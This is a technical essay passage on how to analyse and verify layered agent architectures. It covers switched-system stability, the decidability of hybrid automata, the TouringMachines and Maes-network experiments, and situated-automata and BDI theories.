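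A common function also requires a common target. Ferguson's planning layer steers towards a destination, while the kerb rule only steers away from kerbs, so it is unclear what the function would measure.

Another remedy is to make the arbiter wait between switches. If each controller is exponentially stable alone, some minimum wait, called the dwell time, keeps the whole system stable. For the pair above, the ellipses can stretch the distance by a factor of at most 3.16, while the pull shrinks it as e^(−t). So after time t under one controller, the distance is at most 3.16e^(−t) times what it was, which is less than 1 once t exceeds about 1.15. An arbiter that always waits 1.2 units is therefore safe under any switching rule, whereas the bad rule switched about every 0.05 units.

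To set the waiting time, the designer has to know how much worse each controller can make things at first and how quickly it then recovers. For layered agents, the wait itself is a bigger problem, because a reactive layer is meant to take over immediately. A less strict version limits only the average switching rate, so that the number of switches up to time t may not exceed N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for a burst of quick switches. An emergency can use part of that allowance, but the number of emergencies in heavy traffic depends mostly on the other drivers.

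Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proposed a condition that needs neither a common function nor a waiting time. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which has to fall only while that controller is acting. Whenever the arbiter brings a controller back, that controller's function must be lower than it was when the controller last stopped acting. The straight-line rule meets this condition. The bad rule does not, because V_A is about 9 when A hands over to B and about 820 when A takes over again. To apply the condition, the designer has to know where the machine will be at each switch, which requires a model of the arbiter and the surroundings as well as the controllers.

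These methods have worked on a realistic case. Branicky's thesis analyses an arrangement typically used in aircraft, where a logical "max" rule switches between two controllers. One tracks the commanded motion, and the other holds the wing at a fixed angle to the airflow for safety. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation. Branicky proved stability for a realistic class of cases in June 1995, the year of Wooldridge and Jennings's complaint. Neither controller plans, so the proof covers competition in real time but not the combination of reaction with deliberation.

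### What a computer can decide

Proofs like these take ingenuity, and a designer would rather have a program do them. The usual question is reachability, which asks whether the system can ever get from its permitted starting states to a given bad state, such as a collision. This question is decidable for a class of systems if some procedure stops with the right answer for every system in the class.

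Reachability is decidable for timed automata, which have a finite number of modes and clocks that all run at the same rate. The automaton can reset a clock to zero, and whether it may change mode can depend on how a clock compares with fixed numbers. One could model a layered agent's timing this way, with a planner that answers after two to five seconds and a reactive layer that answers within a tenth of a second, and check whether the car can ever go a full second without a valid command.

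Clocks can take infinitely many values, but Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, showed that only finitely many differences between them matter. They put two sets of clock readings in the same region if the readings agree on three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest number with which the automaton compares it;
- which clocks show exactly a whole number;
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts, which determines which clock will reach its next whole number first.

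All readings in a region allow the same future sequences of modes, so a program can search the regions instead of the readings. In Alur and Dill's example, one clock is compared with numbers up to 2 and another with numbers up to 1, which gives 28 regions. For n clocks, their upper bound is n! × 2ⁿ, multiplied by (2c + 2) for each clock, where c is the largest number compared with that clock. For ten clocks compared with numbers up to 10, this comes to about 10²³. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

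Hybrid automata, control theory's model of systems that jump between modes and change continuously within each, are more general than timed automata because their variables need not run like clocks. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) examined when reachability stops being decidable. They allowed each variable to change at any rate within fixed limits, like the water level in a tank that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second when a valve is open and rises by 1 to 3 when it is shut. Reachability remains decidable if the automaton never compares two variables that follow different limits and resets a variable whenever that variable's limits change. Dropping either restriction makes the problem undecidable. Reachability is undecidable even for a timed automaton with a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause.

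The proof shows that such automata can imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can still carry out any computation. A procedure that decided reachability for all these automata would also decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Layered vehicles generally break the second restriction. When the reactive layer takes over and brakes, the car's position starts to change at a different rate but does not reset. This alone does not mean that such agents defy formal analysis.

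That conclusion does not follow. Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer the question for every member of a class, but we may still be able to answer it for a particular member. The two controllers with the straight-line rule fall outside Henzinger and colleagues' decidable class, because neither x nor y resets at a switch and their rates of change have no fixed limits. But we can easily show that a machine starting on the line at distance 1 from the target never reaches distance 4. Its distance is at most 3.16 during the first half turn, and each later half turn begins closer to the target than the one before.

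Some procedures may run forever but give a correct answer whenever they stop, and Henzinger and colleagues mention a tool, HyTech, that implements them. An engineer can also replace complicated motion with simple bounds that contain it. If the simplified system can't reach a collision, neither can the real one, but a collision in the simplified system doesn't prove that the real one can collide.

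Undecidability also affects architectures that are not hybrid. First-order logic is undecidable, and Wooldridge points out that an agent that reasons in it with a complete set of rules may never reach a decision. Wooldridge and Jennings nevertheless found deliberative architectures the easiest to relate to a theory. The problem can arise even without switching. Branicky proved that smooth differential equations in three variables, with no modes or arbiter, can perform any computation. If undecidability made a design impossible to understand, most computer programs and much of classical mechanics would be impossible to understand too.

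Designers can also restrict an agent to make analysis manageable. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, simplified the decision cycle of Jason, a language for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. In each cycle, Jason selects one event, one plan for dealing with it and one current plan to advance by a step. Their version, LISA, treats goals as beliefs and runs every triggered plan whose conditions hold. They argue that existing software can then check the agent, because all its decisions can be represented as a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Their first theorem assumes that sensor events and reports of success or failure have independent probabilities, which correlated faults would violate. Because LISA has no built-in way to choose between plans, the programmer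 also has to ensure that plans running together do not conflict.

### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work concerns neural network controllers. Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of states in which the network computes a linear formula. The network therefore resembles a switched controller with a great many modes, except that its output does not jump at the boundaries between regions. A single layer of 50 units that reads six state variables can divide the possible states into as many as 18 million regions.

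*Hyperlyve* (2026) trains a second network to serve as a Lyapunov function, then checks in each such region that the function decreases under the machine's exact equations of motion. It enumerates regions over 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved the stability of systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. The paper also shows that checking such a function is co-NP-complete. The question is decidable, and a single state where the function fails to decrease is enough to rule that function out, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

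A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) indicates the size of the problems. Verifiers must certify a neural controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and their three rates of change. Even at this size, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof concerns the approximation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included the same task. Ferguson's car would need several more variables for each nearby vehicle.

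Other projects design the controller and its proof together. One program proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function, and another searches for a state at which the function fails to fall. If it finds one, the first program adds that state to its training examples and tries again. If the search establishes that no such state exists, the result is a proof. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also learns the two together, for machines with known equations, and verifies stability over continuous regions of states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with a machine whose equations are unknown and first estimates them from recorded data. A proof based on the estimated equations applies to the machine only if the error in the estimate stays within a known bound.

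Other work deals with larger collections of controllers. In a column of cars, each of which keeps its distance well on its own, a light touch of the brakes can grow from car to car until someone has to stop. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) develops learned certificates that rule out this kind of growth, apparently the first designed for large systems. None of these results covers the combination found in a layered agent, where the controllers share one vehicle rather than having one each, and some of them are planners whose answers arrive late.

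## How small changes in settings and surroundings change behaviour

Ferguson had no proof of how the simulated car would behave and had to find out by experiment, running the same scene with different settings. In several pairs of runs, a small change determined whether the car arrived or crashed.

### Wall-following that nobody programmed

In one scene the destination lies behind a large obstacle. The reactive layer turns the car away from any obstacle it senses nearby. The modelling layer compares the car's heading with the heading it should have, and turns the car back towards the destination. When both layers submit a command, the suppressor rules always select the reactive layer's command.

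The car follows the contour of the obstacle in a rough circle when its sensors cover an arc of 30 degrees ahead, although the program has no rule for following a wall. If the arc is 25 degrees and everything else stays the same, the car drives in a nearly straight line and hits the obstacle after a few timeslices.

Ferguson explains the difference by how often each layer controls the car. After the car turns away, the obstacle is usually still within the wider arc, so the reactive layer issues another command and takes control again. With the narrower arc, the obstacle drops out of view after one turn. The reactive layer then issues no command, and the modelling layer steers the car back. In the 25-degree run, the two layers took control exactly equally often, and the car kept heading for the obstacle.

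A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how five degrees can matter so much. Suppose a reaction turns the car by 28 degrees, a correction points it straight at the destination again, and the sensors reach either 25 or 30 degrees to each side. The calculation treats the obstacle as a point in line with the destination and ignores how the view changes as the car moves.

- With a reach of 25 degrees, one reaction puts the obstacle out of view. The car's heading alternates between 28 degrees and 0, an average of 14 degrees away from the obstacle.
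- With a reach of 30 degrees, the obstacle is still in view after one reaction, so a second follows. The heading goes from 28 degrees to 56 and then back to 0, an average of 28 degrees.

The average doubles when the reach passes 28 degrees, then stays the same until the reach passes 56. The jump occurs because the number of reactions in a row must be a whole number. So the car can be very sensitive to a setting at one value and insensitive to it nearby. Ferguson tried only the two angles and does not report where the real car's behaviour changes.

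### How far ahead to look

Another setting, the conflict detection horizon, determines how many half-second timeslices ahead the modelling layer checks for conflicts. Ferguson compared horizons of 1 and 3 in two scenes, one with a traffic light that turns green at 8.0 seconds and one with a wall across the road.

| Scene | Horizon of 1 | Horizon of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Car due to pass the light at 9.0 s | Checks at 8.5 s, finds the light green and drives on | Checks at 7.5 s, finds the light red and stops for no reason |
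| Car due to hit the wall at 4.5 s | Detects the wall at 4.0 s and crashes | Detects the wall at 3.0 s and stops in time |

A longer forecast gives the car more time to act, but it also leaves more time for the scene to change. Which effect matters more depends on whether a light or a wall is ahead, and the architecture does not determine this. A horizon of 2, which Ferguson does not report, would have prompted a check at 8.0 seconds for the light and 3.5 seconds for the wall, and might have worked in both scenes. But if the light had turned green half a second later, a horizon of 2 would also have caused the needless stop.

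The crash with a horizon of 1 is slightly puzzling, because the car has half a second's warning and needs only half a second to stop. It probably crashes because no layer in the testbed can act on another layer's message until the next timeslice. At the traffic light, the modelling layer passes the decision to stop to the planning layer. If the same happens before the wall, the delay would use up all the warning the car has.

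Other cars are harder to forecast than walls because they also respond to events. In one scene, a round car and a chevron-shaped car are on separate routes, and the chevron-shaped car is approaching a red light. At 17.5 seconds, the round car's modelling layer predicts that the other car is on course to run the light at 22.0 seconds and will therefore stop. If the designer has set the depth of reasoning to 1, the forecast ends there. At a depth of 2, the layer also predicts that the round car will run into the stopped car. At a depth of 1, the layer detects this second conflict only at 18.0 seconds, and the half-second delay is enough to cause a rear-end collision at 22.0 seconds, which the car with a depth of 2 avoids.

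Ferguson adds in a footnote that the collision was not inevitable. Both cars had deliberately insensitive reactive layers, to make the effect of the modelling easier to see. With ordinary reactions, the round car might have braked in time at either depth, so even this result depends on a setting in another layer.

The modelling layer also has tolerances, which set how far a car may depart from its predicted course before the layer looks for an explanation. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres per second, a following car detected in time that the car ahead was stopping at a junction, but with a tolerance of 2 metres per second it responded too late. The tighter tolerance also led to repeated computation. A person was driving the car in front with a mouse, and its speed kept changing. The following car computed an explanation for each change and, until the junction, reached the same one every time.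 It checks its own progress only when it has no discrepancies left to explain, so a tighter tolerance can make it worse at reaching its destination.

Each of these comparisons is a single scene run at two settings. The sensors had no noise, the steering worked perfectly, and the cars all had the same design. The findings are qualitative. They show that a setting can matter, but not how often or by how much. Ferguson acknowledges this and also places three tasks beyond the scope of the thesis: predicting how an agent will behave in particular situations, explaining why it behaves that way, and generalising to other designs. One would want an underlying theory for those tasks.

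### Maes's network

The TouringMachines results might be peculiar to agents with three layers and a set of suppressor rules. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes an agent built instead from many small modules, each competent at one thing. Its choice of action is an "emergent property" of how the modules excite and inhibit one another.

Like an action in STRIPS, each module has conditions that must hold before it can run and facts it is likely to make true or false. It also has a number called its activation. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) gives the example of a robot that has to sand a board. The module for picking up the board can run only if the board is within reach and the robot's hand is empty. Running it puts the board in the hand, which is a condition of the sanding module.

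To select an action, the program repeats the following steps:

1. Each condition that currently holds adds activation to the modules that require it. Each goal adds activation to the modules that could achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength. Goals already achieved remove activation from modules that would undo them.
2. A module that cannot run yet passes activation back to modules that could supply its missing conditions. A module that can run passes activation forward to modules it would help to make runnable. Every module also reduces the activation of any module that would undo one of its conditions.
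3. If at least one module can run and has more activation than a threshold, the strongest such module runs and its activation returns to zero. Otherwise the threshold falls by 10 per cent and the program starts again at step 1.

Fixed rules determine how much activation passes between modules. Suppose a module with activation α has an unmet condition that N modules could make true. Each of the N gains α/(N × M), where M is the number of facts that the receiving module can make true. Similar divisions apply to the other links.

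Five parameters govern the network. θ is the threshold. φ weights what the agent senses, γ weights its goals, and δ weights the protection of goals already achieved. After each action, the program rescales the modules so that their average activation is π, which therefore determines how much the past influences the next choice. Maes presents the parameters as a way to suit the agent to its task. For example, a higher θ makes the agent more thoughtful but slower, and a higher φ makes it more responsive to its surroundings.

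Setting the network's parameters was difficult. According to Maes, changing one parameter affected the others, so tuning meant running an experiment, noticing that something had gone wrong, adjusting the values and starting again. Sometimes the network stopped choosing anything, or kept running the same modules without making progress. Maes therefore added a second network, whose nine modules monitor the first and adjust its parameters. From random starting values, the second network always arrived at settings it no longer changed. This is only limited evidence that the settings were good, because they counted as good once the second network stopped changing them. It could also settle on different values for the same task on different occasions.

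In a small enough case one can work out the effect of a parameter by hand. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty is standing on food and can see water some way off. It can eat, and it can walk to the water, but it cannot drink yet. Let every satisfied condition and every goal add 1 unit of activation per round, and let the drinking module pass its full activation back to the walking module. (The walking module would also pass some forward to the drinking module, which only speeds up what happens next.)

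| Round | Eat | Drink | Walk to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

If the threshold starts at 3, the animal eats in round 2. If it starts at 9, no module that can run reaches the threshold until round 4, and by then walking has overtaken eating. The animal with the higher starting threshold takes longer to decide, then leaves the food it is standing on to get water, even though it needs water no more urgently than food.

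### One animal in four worlds

The table simplifies a fault that Tyrrell (1993) found while comparing several such mechanisms in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*. His simulated animal has to eat, drink, keep clean, avoid predators and other dangers, return to its den at night, and find mates. Its score is essentially the number of times it mates before it dies. Tyrrell built a standard world and three variants. The first variant changes how well the animal perceives things, and the second makes its navigation less reliable. The third makes its movements less reliable and changes how conspicuous some activities are and how much energy they take.

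Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 6,600 times across the four worlds. With "drives", the program takes the action that best serves the strongest need. Konrad Lorenz's model is similar, except that an unsatisfied need builds up over time like water in a tank. A switching hierarchy selects one subsystem at each level and ignores the rest. In a free-flow hierarchy, which Tyrrell adapted from a robot design by Rosenblatt and Payton, all subsystems contribute preferences, and the program chooses only at the level of individual actions. The last row of the table gives the results for Edmund, a design that Joanna Bryson tested later in the same worlds.

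| Mechanism | Standard | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Lorenz's model | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 |
| Switching hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 |
| Free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 |
| Edmund | 9.12 | 4.02 | 9.67 | 11.23 |

Maes's network did badly everywhere, and Tyrrell tried to repair it over four versions. At first, some modules, such as the one for cleaning, received hardly any activation because they shared their inputs with many other modules and the rules divided the activation among them. He removed that division, then found that modules able to serve several goals were at a disadvantage because the rules also averaged their inputs. When he removed the averaging for goals, the module for approaching food dominated because it received activation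 from three different ways of eating.

Tyrrell argues that adjusting the division cannot solve this problem. Three inputs that all stem from hunger should count roughly once, whereas inputs from hunger, thirst and the urge to mate should add up, and nothing in the links distinguishes the two cases. His fourth version, a compromise between dividing and not dividing, exposed the fault in the example above, where the module for approaching something and the module for using it keep raising each other's activation. Tyrrell calculated that, in a case with two equal needs, the approaching module takes at most five rounds to overtake a module that could satisfy one of the needs immediately, whatever the values of φ and γ.

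Tyrrell tried many other parameter values without removing the faults in Maes's network. But he concedes that Maes had specified her mechanism more precisely than the others, so he had less freedom to interpret it favourably. The free-flow hierarchy benefited from that freedom. In its basic form it scored zero, because the actions for moving collected preferences from so many subsystems that the animal never stopped to eat, drink or mate. Tyrrell added penalties for actions with distant or uncertain rewards and changed the rule for combining preferences, and the hierarchy went from last place to first. He reports that Maes had found her network worked well on planning problems, so its low score in this world does not mean that it would fail elsewhere.

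The ranking can change between these closely related worlds. The switching hierarchy is slightly ahead of drives in the first three worlds, by margins that could be due to chance, but clearly behind in the third variant. Tyrrell warns against reading much into small score differences, because parts of the testing procedure were arbitrary.

Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares a free-flow hierarchy with Edmund, which attends to one branch of its hierarchy at a time but allows interruptions. Edmund beats the free-flow hierarchy in three worlds and loses clearly in the third variant. Averaged over all four, the two are statistically indistinguishable. When Bryson made food much scarcer, the free-flow hierarchy's score in the standard world fell from 8.09 to 4.77, while Edmund's fell only from 9.12 to 8.17. Edmund still lost in the third variant.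 Choosing between the two designs would therefore require knowing the food supply and how much energy running uses, which descriptions of the architectures don't include.

Bryson's first version of Edmund only pursued mates. It lived less than half a day on average, yet scored slightly more than 2, well above Maes's network. She then added other behaviours and watched the animal after each step. It was too reluctant to leave shelter, so she weakened that preference. It then explored so far from home that it sometimes could not find its den at nightfall, so she added a rule for turning back when it was getting lost. Weakening the preference for shelter had fixed the first problem but caused the second, which could not arise while the animal stayed in shelter.

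Six thresholds could not be handled this way. Among other things, they set how readily the animal reacts to a possible predator. Its eyesight is poor, and it often perceives predators that are not there. If it flees too readily, it seldom mates, and if it ignores the danger, it dies young. Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random values and tried to relate the thresholds to the score by linear regression, which fits a separate, constant effect for each one. She learned nothing useful from this because the effects were neither linear nor independent. She then tested each of the best-performing combinations in 800 more runs and kept the best one, which raised the average score by 25 per cent.

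### Whether "emergent" means "impossible to understand"

In all these cases, what the agent does next depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on its body, its surroundings and what it has just done. One can write this as a pair of equations, where a is the state of the agent's controller and e is the state of everything else, including the agent's body:

a′ = f(a, S(e))

e′ = g(e, M(a))

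S describes what the sensors pick up, M describes the effect of the controller's commands, and a′ and e′ are the rates at which a and e change. The architecture supplies only f. Solving the first equation requires knowing how S(e) changes over time, which depends on the second equation. Changing the car's sensing arc changes S, and changing when the light turns green changes g. Either change can reverse the outcome while f stays the same. A theory of the architecture alone therefore cannot predict behaviour.

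Behaviour that arises in this way can still be analysed, at least in the small simulated agents that Randall Beer studies as dynamical systems. His 1995 article *A dynamical systems perspective on agent–environment interaction* uses equations of the form above to analyse agent and environment as one combined system, and argues that behaviour is a property of the two together, not of the agent alone. His work is the best test of the stronger conclusion some people draw, that such behaviour is beyond analysis and that calling it "emergent" amounts to admitting this.

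One of Beer's examples is a simulated insect. A network of five artificial neurons controls each leg, and a sensor can report the leg's angle to the network. Beer left the design of the walking movement to an evolutionary search program, which varied the strengths of the connections and kept the networks that carried the body furthest. When he disconnected the sensor, the insect stopped walking if its networks had evolved with the sensor always working.

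To find out why, Beer examined what such a network does when the leg is held at a fixed angle. It produces no rhythm and settles into a steady state that depends on the angle. When the leg is forward, the network tends towards a state that puts the foot down and pushes the leg back. When the leg is back, it tends towards one that lifts the foot and swings the leg forward. As the leg moves, it keeps changing the state that the network is approaching, so the leg and the network drive each other in a cycle. Networks that evolved without the sensor produce a rhythm by themselves. Two insects can therefore walk in much the same way even though one's rhythm comes from its controller alone and the other's comes from the interaction between controller and leg.

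The second kind of walking is a very clear case of emergence, and Beer's account of it allows one to predict from the steady states that holding the leg still will stop the rhythm. In later work, Beer applied similar methods to an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves from side to side beneath the object, and the distinction between the shapes develops out of that movement, without a separate component that identifies them. Beer explained much of the agent's path by working out, for different positions of the object, which way the agent would move if the object stayed there.

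Emergent behaviour can still be explained, because "emergent" describes only where a behaviour comes from. Ferguson explains wall-following by tracing how each turn changes what the car senses next. Beer's analysis works in the same way but is more mathematical. Tyrrell's version of Maes's network had 29 modules, and he traced one of its worst faults to a loop between two of them.

However, each of these explanations came after someone had built the agent and watched it. Beer's method also depends on a small system, with a handful of neurons whose states change smoothly and surroundings that a few numbers can describe. Ferguson's car has far more complicated surroundings, and its suppressor rules switch abruptly between the commands of different layers.

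## Attempts to give layered agents a formal theory

Beer could explain how the simulated insect walks because one set of equations covered both its controller and its leg. Most researchers who looked for a theory of agents used logic instead, but they too had to connect what happens inside the machine with what happens outside it. An ordinary proof of correctness concerns a program that takes an input, produces an output and stops. Kaelbling points out in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that these traditional methods do not directly suit a system that interacts continually with a changing environment.

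Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein developed an alternative, situated-automata theory. Its central idea, which they define in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, is that a component x of a machine carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value. They write this as K(x, p).

Suppose one bit in the reactive layer of Ferguson's car is on only when a kerb is within half a metre. When the bit is on, it carries the information that a kerb is near, although nothing in the machine resembles a sentence about kerbs. If a low wall could also turn the bit on, it would carry only the information that a kerb or a low wall is near, whatever the designer intended.

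This sets a demanding standard for a theory of an agent. The theory must let an analyst interpret the values inside the machine as statements about the world and prove that those statements are true.

The definition also helps clarify two difficulties with layered agents. Suppose the planning layer reads the sensors at time t₁ and concludes at t₂ that the left lane is clear. Its output carries the information that the lane was clear at t₁, but it carries the information that the lane is still clear at t₂ only if a clear lane can never fill up in the time between.

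Ferguson's censor rule, which deletes obstacle-6 from the reactive layer's input, has a similar effect. Without the rule, an empty input carries the information that no obstacle is within sensor range. Adding the rule weakens this to the information that no obstacle other than obstacle-6 is within range, even though the reactive layer's own program is unchanged.

### Compiling a description of the world into a circuit

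Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe RULER, a program that builds the part of an agent concerned with perception. The designer gives RULER three kinds of statement, which Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate with an example of Kaelbling's:

- what the inputs mean ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining");
- fixed facts (whenever it is raining, the ground is wet);
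- how the world changes (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out).

The designer also states what an output bit should mean, here that the ground is wet whenever the bit is on. RULER then searches for proofs that the ground will be wet and turns them into a circuit. Suppose the agent has a second input bit, which is off only when the sun is not out, and wet ground is still wet a moment later unless the sun is out. The circuit then needs only one stored bit and this rule:

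new wet bit = (rain bit OR wet bit) AND NOT sun bit

| Moment | Rain bit | Sun bit | Wet bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off |
| 1 | off | off | on |
| 2 | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | off |

At moment 2 the rain has stopped, but the agent still has the information that the ground is wet. At moment 4 the bit is off because the ground may be wet or dry. All the logical reasoning took place before the agent started running, so each update takes the same short time however long the proofs were.

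Rosenschein proved that machines built in this way stay correct. Let M(v) be the condition that a stored value v stands for, and M_in(u) the condition that an input u stands for. Let S(φ) be what must be true one moment after the condition φ, and let R(φ) be the value that best represents φ. The machine updates its value by the rule

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v)))

The rule combines what the input guarantees with what the stored value guarantees, derives what must be true a moment later, and stores the result. If the stored value represents something true, the next one will too. Because the designer chooses a starting value that represents something true, every later value also does.

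If one component carries the information that p and another that q, the two together also carry the information that both are true. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a machine stores a lower bound on Fred's age. If one source guarantees that Fred is at least 14 and another that he is at least 18, the machine keeps 18, and a further rule lets it conclude that he can vote. A designer can therefore develop the parts separately and still know what they jointly guarantee. Control theory offered nothing comparable for the two controllers that were each stable but became unstable when combined.

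The proof holds only as long as the designer's facts do. For example, rain does not wet the ground under a tree, so the wet bit of an agent parked there would carry no information about wetness. If the designer could state facts in any language, building the circuit would be an undecidable problem, so RULER accepts only a restricted form of rule, similar to those of the logic programming language Prolog. Even when a circuit exists, the number of components it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The designer can stop RULER early and still have a correct circuit, but it may track less than it could. Rosenschein had run the program only on several small examples.

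A more basic restriction is that no component can carry false information. By the definition of K, x carries the information that p only if p is true in every state of the world in which x has its present value. The present state is one of these, so p is true. Ferguson's modelling layer forecasts what other cars will do, and some of its forecasts are wrong. Under the definition, a forecast that could be wrong does not carry the information that the event will happen.

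The natural remedy is to use probabilities, but then results about the separate parts can no longer be combined. Suppose there are 100 equally common situations and two layers that each monitor whether the lane is clear. The first layer reports "clear" in 50 situations and is right in 45 of them. The second also reports "clear" in 50 and is right in a different 45, and both are wrong in the same five. Each report alone makes it 90 per cent likely that the lane is clear, but when both layers report "clear", the lane is certainly blocked. Rosenschein and Michal Irani proposed that designers state limits on such probabilities that hold whatever else the agent detects. They built a prototype tool for this, but the designer still has to know the limits.

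### Goals, and an arbiter with a theory

Situated-automata theory also covers action. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define goals in terms of information. They assume a fixed overall goal N, for "Nirvana", and count p as a goal of component x if x carries the information that p implies N. A contradiction implies everything, so it is always a goal under this definition. They acknowledge this case and set it aside as trivial.

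Their program GAPPS turns goals into a circuit that selects actions. The designer supplies a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. For example, the goal of being in a room might reduce to following a planned route there. From these, GAPPS produces a list of conditions, each with an action. An action has a separate field for each thing the agent can control, such as the speed of each wheel and speech, and it may leave some fields open.

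To combine two goals, the GAPPS compiler pairs every entry in one goal's list with every entry in the other's. It merges a pair if, in every field, the two actions agree or at least one leaves the field open. A robot can therefore push a block to serve one goal while speaking to serve another. Ferguson's suppressor rules can only delete whole commands, whereas GAPPS searches for an action that serves both goals.

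If no such action exists, the circuit uses the goals' priorities to choose an action. In one example, a robot has three goals in descending order of importance: not to crash, to get a block into a certain room, and not to bother people. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot would have to hit a wall to get behind the block, so no action serves all three goals. The circuit then drops the least important one, and the robot asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot can serve all three goals again and goes back to pushing.

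Kaelbling and Rosenschein report a proof that every action the compiled list permits "leads to" the goal. But for a future goal, an action only has to be consistent with reaching it eventually. They concede that this may seem too weak, and explain that actual progress is hard to define in a way that suits every task. A robot could meet the theorem's condition at every step by standing still and never deliver the block, because each pause is consistent with delivering it later. For Ferguson's car, the theorem would rule out actions that make arrival impossible, but it would not show that the car arrives.

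GAPPS can even accommodate a planner that works while the agent is running. It treats the planner as part of perception, and at each tick the planner outputs either a plan or a signal that it has none yet. The planner has to monitor the conditions its plan depends on and start again if one becomes false. In the worst case it never produces a plan, and the agent acts on its reactions alone.

This design combines reaction with deliberation and has a formal theory, so it is a counterexample to the broad claim that nobody knows how to reason about hybrids. It does not contradict the narrower claim about competing subsystems, because the planner never issues commands of its own and the compiler built the circuit's single action component as a whole. Kaelbling and Rosenschein obtained their proofs by giving up the independence between layers that Ferguson considered the main attraction of TouringMachines.

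### Logics of belief and the programs beneath them

Another line of work describes agents through beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Ordinary logic handles such notions badly because it permits replacing one name for a thing with another in any true statement. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, but Wooldridge and Jennings note that someone may believe that Cronos is the father of Zeus without believing that Cronos is the father of Jupiter. BDI logics therefore contain special operators for belief, desire and intention.

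Most of these logics define the operators through possible worlds. An agent believes p if p is true in every world consistent with its beliefs. This means the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent that knew the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win. A program with limited time, especially one in traffic, cannot work out all these consequences.

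There is also a gap between such a logic and the programs that designers describe in its terms. Suppose the logic contains the axiom that an agent never intends something it believes to be impossible. Labelling a program's lists "beliefs" and "intentions" does not make the axiom true of the program. Someone has to show that the program never adds an intention that conflicts with its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's abstract interpreter, which repeats one processing cycle, narrowed this gap, but Wooldridge and Jennings found it difficult to see how the associated logic could give the architecture a formal meaning. They similarly objected that the interpreter for AGENT0, Yoav Shoham's language for programming agents in terms of beliefs and commitments, cannot be said to execute the language's logic.

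*Unifying Control in a Layered Agent Architecture* finds that BDI theories offer a clear conceptual model of an agent's knowledge, goals and commitments, but little guidance on how the agent makes decisions. In a layered agent, the arbiter makes these decisions.

Wooldridge closed the gap for one system, MYWORLD, by starting with the system rather than with a logic. Designers program MYWORLD's agents directly with beliefs and intentions. Wooldridge wrote a formal model of the system's possible states and the steps between them, then built a logic on that model. In this logic, a statement about what an agent believes is a statement about the architecture's belief structures. The agent need not believe every consequence of its beliefs, and its beliefs can be false. His 1992 thesis had already used the basic method, in which an execution model defines the acceptable runs of a system and each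 run serves as a model for a temporal logic, a logic of statements about time.

An analyst can use such a logic to prove things about the actual system, since every statement refers to something in it. Su and colleagues took a similar approach a decade later in *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents* (2005). They defined beliefs, desires and intentions through what each agent observes, and proposed a way for a computer to check statements about them. But Wooldridge and Jennings call the MYWORLD architecture "somewhat simple" and say that the technique needs testing on more complex ones. MYWORLD has no reactive layer that competes with a planner.

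### What layering takes away

Applying a logic like Wooldridge's requires knowing where the agent's beliefs are, and in a layered agent they may be in several places. *Tagged Behavior-Based Systems* explains how this arises in robots in general. Their sensing, reasoning and movement run in parallel, often on separate, loosely connected processors, and each process keeps its own limited representation of the world and the task. Classical designs instead assume one central store of knowledge.

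In Ferguson's car, for example, the reactive layer works with distances and angles, the planning layer with routes and partial plans, and the modelling layer with statements about the beliefs and intentions of other cars. A logic of intention suits the modelling layer but is of little use for describing a reactive rule triggered at a distance of half a metre.

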